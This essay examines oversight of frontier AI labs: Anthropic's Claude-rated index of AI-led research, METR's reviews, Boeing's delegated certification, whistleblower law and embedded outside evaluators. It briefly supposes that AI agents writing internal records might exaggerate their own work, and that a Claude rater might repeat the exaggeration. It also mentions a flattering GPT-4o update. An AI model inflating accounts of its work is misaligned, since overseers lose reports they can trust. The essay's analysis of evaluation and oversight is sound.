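In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the model does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it had measured.

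Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and it disclosed that its own models had made the ratings. A Claude model was therefore judging how much of the work Claude had led. If agents had written some of the records and exaggerated what they had done, even an impartial rater could have repeated the exaggeration.

Small errors of judgment could greatly change the index. Suppose that 10% of the work is really at AL4 and 80% at AL3. If the rater mistakes one AL3 task in five for AL4, the mistakes add 16 percentage points and raise the index to 26%. The low February figure suggests that such mistakes were rare then, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. But there may also have been less AL3 work in February to mistake for AL4.

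It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would have preferred a high or a low figure. A high figure advertises Claude's abilities and supports the company's warnings about the pace of AI progress, while a low one makes it easier to argue that its models haven't crossed a threshold for automated research. Either way, outsiders could check the index by grading a random sample of 200 tasks from the full logs without seeing the model's ratings. This would let them estimate the true share to within about six percentage points. According to Raj, Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor its key metrics.

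METR has already checked a related claim about the speed of Anthropic's progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation, published in November. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. As in the earlier staff poll, the employees' estimates concern individual output, not the company's overall progress.

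In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it disagreed with the company about the early-warning threshold, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster.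 METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where they have to rely on its word.

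## Protecting internal assessors: Boeing's record and the rules for AI labs

Most people who assess the dangers of an AI model work for the company that wants to release it, and outside reviewers such as METR depend on that company for information. Aircraft manufacturers have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Boeing employees judge the safety of much of Boeing's work on the US government's behalf, and Congress has tried to protect them from their managers.

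### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs meet its safety rules and that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. It has never had enough engineers to do all of this itself, and federal law lets it delegate the work to qualified people outside the agency. One such programme, the Organization Designation Authorization, allows Boeing to perform approved functions on the agency's behalf (FAA, 2020). Boeing does this through a unit of its own employees. A member of the unit might study the test results for a wing part and sign a finding that it complies with the rules. Her signature counts as the FAA's even though Boeing pays her salary. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the practice as nearly universal among manufacturers.

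Before Boeing joined this programme in 2009, the FAA appointed the company's engineering representatives itself and dealt with them directly. Afterwards, Boeing chose them, and they answered to Boeing managers. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw the unit's members, who numbered about 1,500.

The FAA forbids companies from putting undue pressure on these employees, which means interfering, openly or implicitly, with their independent judgment. Testers at AI labs have no comparable status. They don't sign anything on a regulator's behalf, and no agency can discipline their managers for pressuring them. Boeing's record therefore shows how protections stronger than those at AI labs have worked in practice.

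### The 2016 survey and the 737 MAX

Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, while they were certifying the MAX. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of those who answered had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The 39% covers "potential" pressure, which could include a blunt question from a busy manager, so it doesn't show that those members had given in to anyone. The 29% who were worried are more troubling, because the FAA relied on members to report interference. If all of them kept quiet, and members under pressure were no more worried than the rest, the agency would have heard of at most 71% of cases. The true share was probably lower, since people under pressure have more reason to worry.

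Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A member of Boeing's unit had asked colleagues in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several unit members knew of the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA.

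The committee concluded that the arrangement created an inherent conflict of interest, and that some unit members had raised concerns inside Boeing without passing them on to the regulator. This resembles the silence the MUM effect would predict, but the engineers may also have thought the slow response was weak evidence of how trained airline pilots would react. The test result alone does not show whether they were afraid, loyal or unconcerned.

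Better reporting would not have solved everything, because some FAA managers knew of the objections and overruled them. According to Plane & Pilot, the committee also criticized these managers for siding with Boeing against the recommendations of the agency's own specialists. Majority staff prepared the committee's report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so the report represents the Democrats' reading of the evidence. In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department had judged the certification system, including delegation, more favorably, finding it effective but in need of improvement.

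### What Congress changed

The FAA had opened investigations into possible violations of the delegation programme in June 2019 and March 2020, according to a letter from the House Transportation Committee (2020). In August 2020 the agency proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work. Most of the sum, $1,066,655, was for the unit's improper structure.

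That December, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve each new member of a unit like Boeing's. Members may speak directly to FAA staff, and the act made it illegal for supervisors at companies that build large aircraft to interfere with their work. It also extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

Congress defined interference narrowly. It covers harassment, threats and similarly blatant behaviour that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly, as well as giving a member other duties that conflict with the certification work. A manager who shouts at an engineer until she signs has broken the law, but a manager who only mentions every morning that the airline expects its aircraft on Friday probably has not, although the reminders may also get the engineer to sign.

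The ban on conflicting duties covers slightly more, because it applies regardless of what anyone says. An engineer who spends half her week trying to keep a programme on schedule and the other half deciding whether its parts comply has her own reason to want them to comply.

### What formal independence achieved

The act also set up an expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers with such units. Its report on Boeing came out in February 2024, a few weeks after a plug filling an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The experts examined more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewed over 250 people. They found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

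The experts found that Boeing had reorganized the unit's management, which reduced the opportunities for interfering with members or punishing them. But they thought the company could still retaliate against formally independent members, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, including interference with safety officials' independence (FAA, 2025). The agency alleged that Boeing pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX "so Boeing could meet its delivery schedule", although the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply with the standards (quoted in Travel Tomorrow, 2025).

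This case is evidence both for and against the reforms. Someone inside Boeing judged an aircraft unfit even though its delivery date was known, and the regulator found out that the company had resisted that judgment. But the alleged pressure came about three years after Congress had outlawed interference. Even the whole fine, most of which concerned other matters, equals only about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, which was about $66.5 billion.

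The proposed penalties also can't show how often unit members bend their judgments without being pressured, because those members have nothing to report. To find out, the FAA could have its own engineers repeat a random sample of findings without knowing what Boeing's employees had concluded. If 3% of the findings were wrong, a sample of 100 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Repeating the 2016 survey with the same wording would also help, though it would measure only the pressure that members notice.

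### Confidential reports for people who are afraid

If assessors keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, the obvious remedy is a channel that hides their identity, and the best-known example comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

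The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about mistakes they have made or seen. NASA's analysts may phone them with questions before removing their names and returning the identifying part of the form. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident.

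NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that many people will report mistakes when they trust the recipient and get something in return. The total doesn't show how many mistakes go unreported, and nobody ran a comparable system without confidentiality to measure the difference. The promise to waive penalties may matter more than removing the reporter's name, since a pilot who expects an investigation anyway has a strong reason to file a report first.

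Confidentiality is also harder to provide in an AI lab. A report about a bad landing could have come from any of thousands of pilots, but if only six people ran a test, their director can guess who complained. A system shared by several labs would help, because its staff could publish a pattern of concerns without naming the company. But it would only collect concerns that people know they have, so the auditors who read evidence the way their partner hoped would not have used it.

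### Remedies for biased judgment

The most promising remedy for such auditors is to let them reach a conclusion before they learn what their superior thinks. Wilks's experiments support this remedy, and they are stronger evidence than most reforms have. But it may work less well at an AI lab, where assessors usually know that the company hopes to release the model.

A lab could still hide its expectations about particular results. It could give testers two versions of a model without saying which one it wants to launch, or ask staff about a threshold in neutral words, as METR recommended for Anthropic's survey. It could also choose the launch date after the assessment. That would be costly, but OpenAI's testers would then not have known about a launch party before they tested GPT-4o.

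Keeping assessors' agreement with their managers out of pay and promotion decisions addresses a different cause of distortion. It helps when assessors would otherwise soften their findings on purpose, as in Prendergast's model of the yes man. The expert panel's concern about salaries suggests that Boeing had not fully separated pay from agreement. This separation does less to reduce sincere bias, which Moore and colleagues found even in agents paid a fixed fee.

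AI labs have a further difficulty because they often pay staff partly in shares. A tester whose bonus doesn't depend on her findings may still own stock that gains value after a successful launch. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for outside evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company. Many of the people who assess models inside the labs would not meet that standard.

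A lab can also send raw findings to the people who decide. The evidence for this comes from cases rather than experiments. Thiokol's 18-page analysis linked cold weather to leaks, but the single chart that reached NASA headquarters omitted that link. If the officials there had also received the analysis, they could at least have seen it.

But executives can't read every transcript. A workable version would attach the assessor's own unedited conclusion to the summary, with her name and telephone number, and let the executive pick a few test results at random to read. This would keep anyone between her and the executive from altering her findings, but it wouldn't correct her own bias or stop an executive from reading the findings and launching anyway.

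### What the law asks of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on the largest developers, which must publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

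The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a superior that they reasonably believe its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must give them a way to report such a danger anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who reported it, and inform its officers and directors of the reports at least quarterly.

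These provisions are meant for people who have noticed a danger and want to report it. A tester who has talked herself into calling an ambiguous result harmless will not use the channel. She may also have a doubt that falls short of a specific and substantial danger, as did the experts who felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception is fair to honest people who turn out to be wrong, but it also means that sincerely biased statements will often be lawful.

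The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Developers of the most capable models can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. The code asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and suggests signs of one. Leaders should allow staff to challenge decisions about risk. Staff who assess risks should have the independence and incentives to judge them without bias. Anonymous surveys should find that employees are comfortable raising concerns. The company should act on the reports it receives, remind staff of its whistleblower policy every year, and not retaliate against those who take concerns to the authorities.

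A tester's independence and incentives could affect how she interprets a result, even if she never files a complaint. But the code lets companies decide how much independence is enough, and a regulator would struggle to prove that they chose wrongly.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California, it requires large developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no equivalent of California's anonymous channel.

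| Rule | Does it help with a suppressed complaint? | Does it reach a softened judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft certification law of 2020 | Yes | Only if the cause is blatant interference or conflicting duties |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for staff who handle serious risks | Rarely, if the softening was sincere |
| EU code of practice | Yes | In principle, through independence and incentives |
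| New York's RAISE Act | Little | Little |

A rule can still have an indirect effect. If a company must describe its tests publicly, outsiders may notice that it left out an unwelcome one. Lawsuits can reveal more, because courts can order a company to hand over drafts and internal messages. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state attorney general's allegation of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". That is one side's claim, but if the case goes ahead, the documents may show who warned whom and in what words.

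### Twelve safety frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice from the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored only 54%.

They treated risk culture as part of risk governance, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight and transparency. The median score for governance as a whole was 20%, but combining the best practices among the 12 would have earned 75%. This was the widest gap in the study, and it suggests that most companies could have promised much more by copying practices from the others.

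Several of the missing promises concern people who could challenge a chief executive. Only Anthropic described in detail a dedicated executive in charge of risk. It scored 75% on this measure, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision. Staff are then left to guess what their leaders will want.

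Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not reflect actual practice, and that they scored whether commitments were present rather than how good they were. A lab with a low score may routinely listen to its testers without having documented the practice. It is easier to overrate a lab than to underrate one, because a promise to welcome dissent takes almost no effort to write.

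Suppose half of all labs really welcome dissent. If 90% of these labs promise in writing to welcome it, and so do 70% of the others, then finding that promise raises the probability that a lab welcomes dissent from 50% to only 56%. An anonymous staff survey of the kind the EU code suggests would be better evidence, because managers can't write the answers. They can still choose the questions, though, and Boeing's survey reached Congress through a whistleblower.

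### Outside assessors inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside the company can ask to see the first draft of a report as well as the final one, and might hear from an employee who disagreed with both.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives other reasons for embedding evaluators. Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models shortly before release, but the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on a company's procedures and norms, which nobody can learn about by querying a model.

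A separate METR review, begun before the pledges and published in November, shows what access to internal records can reveal. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, in which the company wrote that it was plausible the speed-up did exceed two. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and a reader who knew only the public version could not have seen how close the estimate was to two.

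The two companies have granted their embedded evaluators very different terms.

| Host and evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six people with access close to that of the company's own risk teams | No veto over findings; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | One chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
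| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six people for four months, with agreed models and questions | Own conclusions; OpenAI can have confidential evidence removed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | Own report, but no results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gives METR's staff company laptops and office space, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages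 its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Apollo Research's assessors at OpenAI may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. If an unauthorized employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to an NPR article reproduced in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

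That rule is hardest on an employee with a vague doubt about a launch, who most needs an outsider to talk to. She would have to tell her employer that she wanted to discuss it, weeks after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An investigator would look there for the warnings that testers gave one another about the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

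Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but may publish nothing about it. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors will receive an account that no OpenAI manager has shortened, even if the public does not.

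Under OpenAI's other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and Goodfire will study how OpenAI's models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR had proposed a broader assessment. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what the assessors examine. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the evaluators' own announcements support the article's main facts. thezvi is glad that the assessments are happening but says they fall short of Altman's pledge.

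### When the evaluator depends on the host

An embedded evaluator can become like the internal assessor she was meant to check. She needs the company's permission to stay, works beside its staff and may hope for better access next year. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the current arrangement as a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to agree on a fuller assessment in early 2027. Both evaluators therefore have a reason to avoid offending OpenAI this winter, even if no one there would hold a harsh report against them.

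A company can get milder reports without influencing anybody, by choosing which evaluators to invite back. If four honest evaluators put the chance of a serious problem at 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, their average is 7.5%. If the company invites back only the two least worried, the average falls to 3%, although nobody has changed their estimate. NDTV notes that experts have raised this concern about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI also screens the individual Transluce employees who will work there for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. At Boeing, by contrast, the regulator approves the people who assess the company.

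Money is a smaller problem than it might be. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either. But small nonprofits may not be able to do unpaid evaluations on a large scale. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asks in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* who will pay for the work. If the labs do, evaluators will face the same conflict of interest that auditors have always had. Goodfire's position is already delicate, because The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

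Evaluators can also depend on the products of the company they are evaluating. When outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. This meant relying on summaries again instead of reading all the records themselves, and Mother Jones quotes the researchers' admission that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

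Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But in 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, examined how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Fed staff told him that inspectors had grown deferential to the banks where they worked, and that people at the Fed were afraid to speak up to their own superiors. These inspectors had legal powers, which METR's team at Anthropic lacks, and the banks did not pay their salaries or decide whether to invite them back.

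Some of the evaluators' terms guard against unspoken deference to the company. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see whether Transluce stopped asking. METR can publicly dispute a redaction. An evaluator could also send its first conclusions to an outside body before discussing them with the company, and later publish every change with the reason for it. If the conclusions grew milder after each meeting although the company had supplied no new evidence, readers could suspect deference.
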